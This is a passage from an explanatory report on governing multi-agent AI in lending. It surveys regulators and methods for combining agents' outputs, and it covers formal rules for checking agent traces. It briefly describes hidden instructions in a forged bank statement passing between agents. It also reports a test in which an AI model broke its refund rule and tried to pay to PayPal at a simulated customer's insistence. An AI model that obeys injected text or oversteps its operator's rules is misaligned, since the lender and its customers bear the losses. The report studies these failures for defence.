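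The FCA's Consumer Duty, introduced in July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm and monitor the outcomes customers receive, including differences between groups. Monitoring outcomes suits a system with many components because the firm has to examine their combined result. For business lending, however, the Duty generally applies only to regulated credit. It would normally cover a £20,000 loan to a sole trader but not a loan to a limited company, so much of the invented lender's business would fall outside it.

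The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI, including agents. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' "wait and see" approach. The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection and senior managers' personal accountability apply to AI.

The industry has been less eager for guidance. In its *Response to call for views* (2025), the banking trade body UK Finance says it is unclear how existing principles on liability, human oversight and explainability apply to agentic AI, but it warns against premature guidance and asks for more discussion with regulators. Small lenders might well prefer imperfect guidance, because they are less able than large banks to afford lawyers to manage the uncertainty.

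UK authorities have been more specific about how AI systems interact across firms than about how they interact within one firm. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading models could amplify market shocks by taking similar positions. It also said a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. A bank's own validators could miss both problems, because either can arise without a fault in any one firm's system.

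### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. The draft applies to all financial institutions, in proportion to their size and use of AI, and explicitly covers generative AI and AI agents.

Under the draft, the board and senior management oversee AI risk. The firm keeps an inventory of its AI and assesses each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The controls cover development, testing, monitoring and later changes. At the lender, the orchestrator would score high on reliance if it released funds without a person's approval. MAS proposed a twelve-month transition after it issues the final guidelines, so firms should check for a final text and its date before relying on the draft.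 MAS guidelines are not law, but how well a firm follows them can affect how MAS assesses the firm's risk.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency for the digital sector, published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in all industries in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. IMDA's Lee Wan Sie says in The Asian Banker's *How much authority should banks give AI agents?* that institutions must define the limits of an agent's authority and how they will govern it.

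The IMDA framework addresses interaction between agents much more directly than most financial rules do. It recommends testing agents together as well as individually, since new problems can appear when they collaborate. A Singapore bank could use the MAS draft to decide how much control a use needs and the IMDA framework to decide how to test the agents. The IMDA framework leaves the bank to choose the pass mark for those tests.

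### Hong Kong

Hong Kong's banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), announced its "ART" framework on 15 October 2026. ART stands for accountability, resilience and trust (Compliance Week, *Hong Kong regulator sets accountability, resilience, trust rules for bank AI*, 2026). The framework is meant to give banks a clear basis for developing and deploying AI, according to 卢's *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI* (2026).

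The framework followed extensive trials in the HKMA's generative AI sandbox, a programme in which banks test new systems in a controlled setting. More than 60% of the use cases in the second round explored agentic AI. One example listed by the Hong Kong Government (2025), multi-agent AI for managing credit portfolios, is close to the invented lender's business. In August 2026 the HKMA announced another group of trials, covering work such as customer onboarding, payments and insurance claims. Some will examine how AI can oversee other AI applications. A supervising agent may catch errors faster than a person could, but it is also another component to govern, and it may miss the same errors as the agents it supervises if it uses the same language model.

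On 2 November the HKMA published a discussion paper on the governance of agentic AI in banking. Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, a response by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, describes the paper as preliminary. The HKMA paper creates no new obligations and does not change or interpret existing ones. Its proposals include telling customers about the use of agents, offering human help and review, and making agents' actions traceable.

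Thornhill uses an invented loan applicant, Mei Lau, to show what traceability can and cannot do. Mei needs a monthly income of HK$30,000 to qualify, and she earns HK$24,000 in salary and HK$6,000 from a contract for services. In one version, the bank's agent mistakes the contract payments for transfers between her own accounts, and a reviewer uses ordinary records to correct the error. In the other, the agent correctly applies a rule that excludes income from contracts that can be ended on less than 90 days' notice. When Mei asks why the rule excludes this income, the reviewer cannot answer, and better logs would not help, because he has no documented reason for the rule.

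Thornhill's example has only one agent, and she has not tested her proposals with a bank or its customers. The first version becomes harder with several agents. If the document reader mislabels the payments and the scorer then rejects the income, a refusal notice based only on the scorer's log would give Mei the wrong thing to dispute.

EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026) reports that the HKMA has also raised the idea of a registry of material AI agents, as a topic for discussion and not a requirement. A registry would be more useful for multi-agent systems if it recorded which agents can instruct each other, as well as who owns each one.

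The HKMA launched Project SAGE on the same day as the discussion paper to study agents that carry out financial tasks under delegated authority. The HKMA and an expert group will examine how to verify an agent's identity and permissions, and how systems from different providers can communicate. Cheng (2026), in *Know your agent*, describes the project as a response to the governance and security risks of agents that transact autonomously. The project could eventually help a lender deal with an agent that belongs to an applicant's accountant. Gong notes that in conventional finance a software agent cannot act as a counterparty until account opening, identity checks and the allocation of liability are complete.

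Hong Kong's Financial Secretary, Paul Chan, said that agents can perform tasks but regulatory responsibility stays with the institution, according to Now財經台's *【金融科技周】陳茂波:金融機構需承擔AI代理監管責任*. Raymond Chan, the HKMA's head of enforcement, said the regulator would never accept a bank's excuse that a machine caused a failure in its controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026).

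The HKMA is encouraging adoption too. It expects banks to write long-term business plans that address agentic AI, according to Linklaters' *Asia financial regulatory bulletin April 2026* (2026). The industry welcomed the discussion paper, though Lai (2026) warns in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* that smaller banks could struggle with model governance.

香港中通社's *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包 料明年推出* (2026) reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator is considering whether firms need further guidance on agentic AI. The HKMA is also developing a toolkit to help banks and regulators judge whether individual AI uses are reliable. It is working with the Bank for International Settlements' innovation hub, the FCA and the Saudi central bank, and hopes to launch the toolkit in early 2027. As with the OCC's framework, the toolkit's effect will depend largely on how broadly a bank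 defines a use.

### The Financial Stability Board's consultation

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial authorities, consulted in 2026 on sound practices for AI in finance. It can't impose them on firms, but national regulators may draw on them.

In one of two responses that argue for more attention to agents, Stephen T, an individual respondent, writes that the FSB's discussion of risk treats agents mainly as tools that the institution deploys. He also wants it to cover disputes in which a customer or counterparty later denies having authorised an agent's action. A bank that cannot show who authorised an action, and within which limits, may have to pay compensation.

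IMDA makes more technical suggestions, such as "taint tracing", which follows untrusted data through every workflow and interaction. The lender would start the trace at an applicant's uploaded documents. If a forged bank statement contained hidden instructions, the trace would show whether they could pass from the document reader to the orchestrator.

IMDA also suggests controls on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A firm could allow connections only to approved servers, filter out sensitive data and log the traffic. IMDA calls MCP the de facto protocol for communication between agents, but Gong describes another, Agent2Agent, which Google introduced specifically for agents to coordinate tasks. Controls on MCP alone would miss agents that communicate by another protocol or through a shared file.

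The texts compare as follows.

| Jurisdiction and text | Binding or advisory | Covers agents | Addresses interaction between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Binding; high-risk credit duties start on 2 December 2027 | Yes, through its general definition | Briefly, as interaction with other AI systems |
| EU: DORA | Binding | Yes, as technology and not by name | Only as links between technology assets |
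| UK: SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations | Where they meet the definition of a model | Only as interdependencies between models |
| UK: Consumer Duty | Binding | Yes, whatever the technology | No, but it covers the combined outcome |
| Singapore: MAS draft guidelines | Advisory | Yes, by name | Mainly assesses individual uses |
| Singapore: IMDA framework | Voluntary | Yes, by name | Yes, including joint testing |
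| Hong Kong: HKMA discussion paper | Advisory | Yes, by name | Sandbox trials and Project SAGE examine it separately |
| International: FSB consultation | Advisory | Yes, mainly as firms' own tools | IMDA's response asks for more detail |

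## Choosing how the components' outputs are combined

The lender's components will sometimes give conflicting results for an application. The credit scorer may return an excellent result for a business whose bank statements the fraud checker flags as forged. The coordination rule determines whether the flag stops the loan or only lowers a score. The people who answer for the loans should choose this rule because it determines how much each component's result affects the decision, though developers can easily treat it as a technical setting.

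*Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) describes an experiment at the Spanish bank Santander in which six language-model reviewers assessed six designs for keeping computers in agreement when some of them malfunction. Each reviewer had a speciality, such as formal proof or low running costs, and all six designs met the experiment's fixed requirements. No design passed when any reviewer could veto it, but all six passed when the researchers averaged the reviewers' scores and set a pass mark of 0.6. Under two intermediate rules, which the reviewers helped to write and revise, two and three designs passed. The researchers ran each rule only once and did not test which one was right. But the designs and the reviewers stayed the same, so the choice of rule almost certainly explains the different results.

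### Weighted averaging

Suppose three of the lender's components score each application from 0 to 1, where 1 is the strongest case for lending. One application gets 0.95 from the credit scorer, 0.90 from the pricing agent and 0.10 from the fraud checker. The lender weights these scores at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and approves any application with a total of at least 0.70. This one gets:

0.4 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.76

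The loan passes despite strong signs of fraud. Even a fraud score of zero would have left the total at 0.74. With these weights, the fraud checker can never stop an otherwise perfect application, because the other two scores can contribute up to 0.80 to the total. To do so, it would need a weight above 0.3. This follows from four numbers in a settings file, and perhaps nobody at the lender intended it.

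Averaging works best when several components estimate the same quantity, such as the probability of default, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. It works badly when one component finds a reason not to lend at all, such as a forged bank statement. A good credit score does not make up for the forgery, especially if the score was calculated from the figures on that statement.

An auditor can recompute the total in seconds if the lender kept all three scores and not just the 0.76. The auditor would also want to know who chose the weights and whether the scores are comparable, since a statistical model's 0.90 may be a tested probability of repayment while a language model's 0.90 may be a number it generated that nobody has tested. Refusals are harder to explain. Regulation B requires the lender to give the principal reasons, but several middling scores can together lead to a refusal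 without any one of them being an obvious principal reason.

### Majority vote

In a majority vote, each component approves or refuses, and the lender follows the side with more than half the votes. The application above would pass by two votes to one. The rule has the same weakness as averaging here, because two components that do not check for forgery outvote the one that does.

If the agents vote, the lender has to specify how votes are cast and counted, because different methods can produce different winners from the same opinions. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compares seven ways for agents to settle a discussion. Three require agreement from more than 50%, more than 66% or all of the agents. In the other four, each agent casts one vote, approves as many answers as it likes, ranks the answers, or divides up to 25 points among them. The lender also has to decide what happens in a tie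 or when a component fails to respond.

The usual argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is more likely to be right as the group grows. A majority of three voters who are each right 80% of the time is right about 90% of the time, and a majority of five about 94%. Language models' errors are often not independent, so the vote count is much less informative to an auditor than it looks.

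### Unanimous veto

Under a unanimous veto, the loan goes ahead only if no component objects, so the fraud checker would stop this application. The price is more wrongful refusals. Suppose five reviewers each wrongly veto 4% of good applications, independently of one another. The chance that a good application meets at least one wrongful veto is:

1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18.5%

The lender would reject almost one in five good applicants, although each reviewer passes 96% of good applicants. Each reviewer would have to reject only about 0.8% of good applicants to bring the combined rate down to 4%. The lender would reject fewer good applicants if the reviewers' mistakes overlapped, and only 4% if the mistakes were identical. But reviewers that make identical mistakes also miss the same frauds.

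*The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026) measured a similar trade-off on 300 artificial credit memos. A language model checked each memo against six requirements, for example that the income in the affordability calculation matched the income stated elsewhere. Liu ran the same model three times and compared counting a defect if any run flagged it, which resembles a veto, with counting it only if at least two runs did.

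| Model | Rule | Defects caught | False alarms on clean checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Any flag | 92.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Majority | 84.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Any flag | 95.6% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Majority | 84.0% | 4.8% |

The better rule depends on the cost of each error. Liu calculated that, if 2% of checks had a defect, the majority rule would be cheaper as long as a missed defect cost less than roughly 15 to 55 false alarms, depending on the model. Above that, a single flag should be enough. If a false alarm takes ten minutes of a loan officer's time, missing a false income on an $80,000 loan is probably far worse than 55 false alarms. The majority rule may be better if each false alarm loses a good customer. These break-even points are rough, because the memos were artificial and 37% of the checks in the study had defects, far more than in practice.

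Liu also tried dividing the six requirements among three agents. On most of the models, the three agents caught more defects than a single agent did, but they also raised more false alarms and used more than twice as much text. At the 2% defect rate, dividing the requirements was never the cheapest option.

A veto gives an auditor a clear record of which component stopped the loan and why. The auditor should also check how often employees override vetoes. If they override nine fraud flags in ten, the veto is closer to advice in practice.

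### Debate with a judge

In a debate, each agent first answers alone. The agents then read each other's answers and may revise their own, usually for a fixed number of rounds. Finally, a judge, who may be a person or another model, decides, though some designs end with a vote. At the lender, one agent could make the case for a loan and another the case against, with a loan officer as the judge.

*Structured Debate Improves Corporate Credit Reasoning in Financial AI* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared structured debate between agents with a single agent that looked for both favourable and adverse signs about a corporate borrower. Debate produced more rigorous analysis, and credit professionals found its reports more useful, but it took longer. The study measured time, reasoning and readers' ratings, so its results don't show whether debate improves predictions of default.

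Debate has a weaker record on questions with known answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested five copies of a small language model on seven sets of questions. A single copy averaged 72.1% accuracy, a majority vote without discussion reached 76.9%, and the best form of debate reached 73.8%. When a central agent merged the answers in each round, accuracy fell to between 65.5% and 66.7%, below that of a single copy.

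Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model of belief. Let p be the probability that an agent gives the right answer. In each round, the agent counts its peers' answers as new evidence and moves towards them. If the peers are right equally often, they pull the agent towards the truth and away from it in proportions that cancel out:

expected p after the round = p before the round

Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The agents may well agree more after the debate, but on average they are no more likely to be right.

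This result depends on the agents being alike. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares it with a competing theory by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat a majority vote under other conditions. Model size may matter too. In legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) reports that consensus generally worked better than voting for models with at least 30 billion parameters. Models with around 8 billion did better with voting, because in discussion they often adopted the first or dominant argument even when it was wrong. But Choi and colleagues also tested a model with 32 billion parameters, and voting still accounted for most of the gain.

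Debate leaves a readable transcript, but the lender should also save each agent's first answer before the discussion starts, so that an auditor can see which agents changed position and after which message. An auditor can't infer how the group behaves from tests of its individual agents. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) found, in tasks that included credit scoring, that a group's bias could not be predicted from the bias of the models in it.

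### Selection by past performance

A firm can also compare its components' recent results and follow the best one, or give it more influence. In their August 2026 survey, *Agentic Quantitative Trading*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues describe ContestTrade, a trading system that ranks its agents by market feedback. They warn that repeated ranking may keep favouring the same agents and reduce the variety of strategies.

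Lenders get slower and less complete feedback than traders do. A borrower may take a year or more to default, by which time the economy may have changed. The lender also sees repayment only on the loans it made. If one scorer would have approved a bakery that the lender refused, the lender won't find out whether that scorer was right.

It is also hard to predict which model will be best on a particular case. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, trained a program to choose among 15 models for each question. The chosen models were right 90.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the best single model used throughout, a difference well within the margin of error. An auditor should ask for the rankings as of the day of the decision and the number of completed cases behind them, since a lead based on 40 loans may be luck.

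### Hard constraints first, then optimisation

The last approach removes every option that breaks a fixed rule and then chooses the best of the rest. Suppose the pricing agent proposes twelve combinations of amount, rate and term. Ordinary software deletes those with a rate above the legal cap or an amount above the lender's limit, and deletes all twelve if a fraud check is still open. The lender then picks the remaining offer with the highest expected profit. Under weighted averaging, a high enough profit could outweigh a breach of the cap, but here the software has already deleted any offer that breaches it.

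This is probably the easiest rule to audit, since an examiner can submit forbidden offers and see whether any get through. But the software can enforce only the constraints that someone thought to write, and it relies on the data it receives. A minimum revenue of $100,000 does not keep out a smaller business if the document reader has misread its tax return. Optimisation also tends to push offers towards the limits, so most of the lender's offers may sit just below the rate cap. The rule also needs a default for cases where no option meets the constraints, such as sending the case to a loan officer.

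### Why agreement can mislead

Five approvals look like stronger evidence than one. How much stronger depends on the correlation between the reviewers' errors, written ρ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If n reviewers estimate the same quantity and each estimate has variance σ², a measure of its typical error, the variance of their mean is:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

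Adding reviewers shrinks the part of the variance that is divided by n but does not change σ²ρ. With five reviewers and ρ = 0.6, the variance is 0.68σ², so the five are equivalent to about 1.5 independent reviewers (1/0.68). Even an unlimited number of reviewers at this correlation would be equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones (1/0.6). *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies the same formula to agents' votes.

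The example is realistic. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five language models had a correlation of about 0.52 and were equivalent to roughly 1.6 independent evaluations.

Using models from different suppliers reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A lender that picks the three most accurate models on the market may therefore get three that fail on the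 same loan applications.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that a model acting as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly related ones, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistakes. The AI supervisors in Hong Kong's trials could therefore miss errors even in agents built on a different model.

Newer studies have found similar results. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost always have been right. Established methods of giving the better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that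 of independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

The evidence closest to finance is Zhang's *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks from February to November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, they unanimously recommended buying 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a market fall. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, making the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an estimated 64.9% for independent voters. Zhang asked each model separately, so they agreed without communicating or colluding. The data come from Zhang's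 own trading system and mostly cover technology stocks, so results could differ in other markets.

Even the correlation between pairs of models can understate how often all of them fail together. Chen points out that a rule that picks one of the models' answers must fail whenever they are all wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed one minus the rate at which that happens. In a test of 67 models, all of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate that the correlations between pairs implied. That figure is imprecise because it represents only 17 problems. But a lender can run the same test on old applications with known outcomes by counting how many all its reviewers got wrong.

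Errors don't always overlap so much. In *TriAgent* (2026), a committee classified the sentiment of sentences from financial news. When at least one member of a pair misclassified a sentence, both did so only 13–15% of the time. For the lender, the best way to vary the components is probably to give them separate evidence. A component that checks revenue against tax records obtained directly from the authorities can catch a misreading that three models using the same extracted figure would all repeat.

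### How trading systems combine their agents

Hua and colleagues reviewed 20 trading systems built on language models, of which 17 used several agents. A system can use more than one method:

| Method | Systems out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Aggregation: combine several agents' outputs into one decision | 15 |
| Selection: keep the candidates with the best results | 5 |
| Debate: have agents challenge each other's evidence | 3 |
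| Gating: block any output that breaks a set rule | 2 |

Aggregation is convenient, but Hua and colleagues note that summarising several views can lose detail. They consider debate better suited to major portfolio decisions than to rapid trading, because each additional agent or round requires more model calls. AgenticAITA, one of the two systems with gates, requires each stage to return its output in a fixed format and blocks unsafe actions before execution. A strict gate may also block useful trades that don't fit the format.

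The survey covers research systems, not a sample of those that banks and brokers use, but it suggests that designers have worked much more on combining agents' opinions than on deciding when one agent's opinion should stop a trade. Few of the systems tested which agent to trust or when to block an action. Under the market access rule, brokers could not rely on combined opinions alone.

### What happens to errors when agents work together

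*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google and MIT, is the largest controlled comparison of ways to organise agents. It tests a single agent and four multi-agent arrangements on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 260 combinations in all. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and computing budget, so that a multi-agent arrangement could not perform better simply by using more computation.

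One set, Finance Agent, consists of tasks for an entry-level financial analyst. A single agent completed 34.9% of them on average, and every team did much better.

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Gain on Finance Agent over a single agent | Error amplification, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them | 57% | 17.2 |
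| Decentralised | Agents debate with each other | 75% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the agents, who can also talk to each other | 73% | 5.1 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results | 81% | 4.4 |

The gains came from tasks that divide naturally. To analyse a merger, for example, one agent could read regulatory news, another could read the company's filings and a third could assess the effects on its operations, before the orchestrator combined the findings. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Averaged over all six sets, teams made almost no difference.

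The error amplification of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the agents' logs, of how far failures spread and how much extra work they cause. It does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, teams had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of a single agent. The independent arrangement never compared the agents' answers, so the 17.2 is not a result for majority voting either. It does suggest that a person or a program should check outputs before they are combined.

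This seems to conflict with the finding of Choi and colleagues that a central agent made answers worse, but the tasks were different. Their central agent merged several answers to one short question, and could replace a right answer with a wrong one. In Finance Agent, the orchestrator divided up a large piece of research, so each agent contributed something the others lacked. A loan application involves both kinds of task. Agents that read tax returns and check identities do separate jobs, while agents that each assess the same credit file are answering the same question.

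Kim, Gu and colleagues' most robust result was that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a single current model may already be past that point on many financial tasks. A lender should test one good agent before paying for a team. In the study, coordination overhead was 285% of the single agent's work in the centralised arrangement and 515% in the hybrid.

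### Matching the rule to the decision

No single rule for combining outputs suits every decision in the lender's workflow. The choice of rule depends mainly on whether the components estimate the same thing, whether one component's adverse finding can be decisive, and which kind of error is worse.

| Decision | Suitable rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the chance of default from several scorers | Weighted average | High and low estimates partly cancel |
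| Flag possible defects in a credit file | Majority if false alarms are expensive; any flag if misses cost far more | The lender can calculate the break-even point from its own error rates |
| Stop a suspected fraud | Veto by the fraud checker, which a named employee can lift | A good credit score does not answer the objection |
| Decide on a large, unusual loan | Debate, with a loan officer as judge | Such cases are few, and the officer benefits from seeing both arguments |
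| Choose a scorer for the coming year | Past performance | The lender can wait for enough completed loans |
| Set the amount, rate and term | Hard constraints, then optimisation | Profit must not buy an exception to a legal cap |

The lender could apply these rules in sequence, starting with its hard constraints, then the fraud veto, and finally the average of the credit scores. The application with a fraud score of 0.10 would go to a loan officer before any software calculated the 0.76.

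## Writing the rules so that a machine can check them

Software can delete an offer above the rate cap only if someone has written the cap unambiguously. That is easy for a single number but harder for a rule about the order in which several components act, such as a ban on paying a borrower before sanctions screening. Formal specification means writing such rules in a mathematical language that gives each one an exact meaning, so a program can check whether the system obeyed them.

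### States, events and traces

The state of the lender's system is everything that is true of it at one moment. For example, a bakery's application might be approved, its fraud check closed, and its payee account number ending in 4471. An event, such as a screening finishing or the orchestrator releasing funds, changes the state or adds to the record. A trace is the ordered record of the events in one run. A specification divides all possible traces into those that comply and those that don't.

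A safety property forbids something, such as the orchestrator releasing funds to an unscreened applicant. Every breach happens at a particular event, and nothing that follows can repair it, so a program that checks each event before it happens can block the breach. The simplest safety property is an invariant, a condition that must hold at every step, such as the rate staying at or below the cap.

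A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, such as a notice to every refused applicant. An unfinished trace can't violate it, because the notice may still come. A deadline makes the duty much easier to check. Regulation B normally gives the lender 30 days, so by day 31 a missing notice is a definite breach. Software can't block a failure to act, but it can alert an employee on day 25.

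The lender needs both kinds, because a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an agent that books business travel. One rule requires the agent to check the distance before booking, and another forbids flights under 500 km. An agent that checks the distance and then stops breaks neither rule, so the paper adds a duty to complete the booking.

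### Temporal logic

Ordinary logic joins statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if". Temporal logic adds operators for time.

| Formula | Meaning | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| G p | p holds at every step | The rate never exceeds the cap |
| F p | p holds now or at some later step | The applicant eventually receives a notice |
| X p | p holds at the next step | The orchestrator's next action after a fraud flag is to alert an employee |
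| p U q | p holds until q happens, and q does happen | The file stays locked until a review, which must take place |
| p W q | p holds until q happens, or throughout if q never does | No release until screening, and none at all without it |
| p S q | q happened earlier, and p has held since | Nobody has changed the payee details since the screening |

Anand and colleagues use W for the distance check. With U, an agent that never checked the distance would break the rule even if it never tried to book.

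These operators work on a fixed list of true-or-false statements. They can't express "within 24 hours", or "the same applicant" when the lender doesn't know in advance who will apply. Metric first-order temporal logic adds variables and time windows. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses this logic with MonPoly, an existing program for checking traces, to check the recorded actions of AI agents.

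### One rule from English to symbols

Suppose the lender has this rule: it may release funds only if it completed sanctions screening of the same applicant within the previous 24 hours, and after the last change to the payee details. Three kinds of event matter:

- screened(a): a sanctions screening of applicant a finishes and finds no match;
- changed(a): someone changes the payee details of applicant a;
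- release(a): the orchestrator releases funds to applicant a.

With ¬ for "not", → for "if … then" and ∀a for "for every applicant a", the rule becomes:

G ∀a ( release(a) → ( ¬changed(a) S≤24h screened(a) ) )

Funds can go to an applicant only if a screening of that applicant finished within the last 24 hours and nobody has changed the payee details since.

The English rule requires only a completed screening, so read literally, it would allow a payment to an applicant whose screening found a match. Writing the formula exposes this gap, and the definition of screened(a) closes it by adding "finds no match". The compliance team should make such choices, but in practice a programmer may make them without noticing.

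Now take a trace from one Monday, assuming that the fraud checker also runs the sanctions screening.

| Time | Event | Why it looks permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The fraud checker screens a bakery and finds no match | Screening is its job |
| 11:30 | The document reader enters a new payee account from the bakery's letter | It may update applicants' details from documents |
| 13:00 | The fraud checker screens a florist and finds no match | Screening is its job |
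| 14:00 | The orchestrator releases $80,000 to the bakery's new account | The loan is approved, and the bakery passed screening that morning |

A list of permissions would allow all four events, and so would a check that the bakery had passed screening in the past 24 hours. A check for a screening after the last change would also pass if it ignored the applicant's name, because the florist was screened at 13:00. The formula fails at 14:00 because the bakery's details changed after its only screening. A program that evaluates the formula before the release can block the payment and request a new screening.

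In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) built four traces of this kind. In one, an agent changes a file after its anti-money-laundering check. In another, an agent makes a third transfer when the limit is two. A guard that checked each action separately would miss all four breaches, but their system, ContrAgent, detected them all. The traces don't show how often such breaches occur.

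The formula still has a hole. Suppose a screening starts at 10:00 with the old account, the details change at 10:01, and the screening finishes at 10:02. The formula is satisfied, but nobody has screened the new account. The lender can fix this by recording which payee details d each screening and each release used:

G ∀a,d ( release(a,d) → ( ¬changed(a) S≤24h screened(a,d) ) )

This kind of error is more likely when several components work on shared data at the same time. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) points out that tests of each subtask's output don't check for outdated data passing between agents.

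### Policies on paths

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, subtitled "Policies on Paths", offer a general form for such rules. They treat a policy as a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s, Σ) = a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s is the action it proposes, and Σ is the relevant state of the whole organisation. The output is the probability that the action would break the policy, which is either 0 or 1 for a strict rule.

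For the screening rule, s is the release and P contains the orchestrator's earlier steps. But the document reader changed the payee account, so the change may be missing from P, and the lender needs Σ to find it. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an information barrier at a financial institution. An agent on the advisory side reads confidential data about a pending deal and then delegates a task to an agent on the trading side. Neither agent breaks a rule by itself, so the breach is visible only in a record that covers both.

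Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It can stop the pricing agent from ever releasing funds, but it can't make the orchestrator's permission to release them depend on what happened at 11:30.

Prompting, which means putting the rule in the model's instructions, makes a forbidden action less likely, but nothing stops the action if the model proposes it anyway. Prompting is therefore not a case of the function. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an example with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was instructed to send refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. When a simulated customer insisted on PayPal, the model tried to send the money there.

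Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, so that an auditor who enters the same inputs gets the same answer. They combine several policies into one score, the probability that an action breaks at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The combined score could therefore stop an action that scores low on every policy. The calculation also treats the risks as independent, which they often aren't.

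The framework is conceptual and has no experiments behind it. Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, which is developing a product based on the framework. The product treats the scores as severity ratings because nobody has yet compared them with actual breach rates. For legal duties, the lender should probably use only policies that return 0 or 1, since an examiner could do little with a 30% chance that a payment breached sanctions.

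### What enforcement costs

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, which checks an agent's proposed actions against rules about the sequence of actions. A developer might write a rule that the agent can open an order only after identifying the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. When the model proposes an action, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logic. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, then checks whether the run could still end with every rule satisfied. If not, Agent-C discards the action and the model tries again.

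They tested it on τ-bench, which has 115 simulated customer service tasks for retail and 50 for an airline. In the table, "success" means the agent completed the task and followed the rules.

| Model and tasks | Compliance, without → with Agent-C | Success, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
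| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

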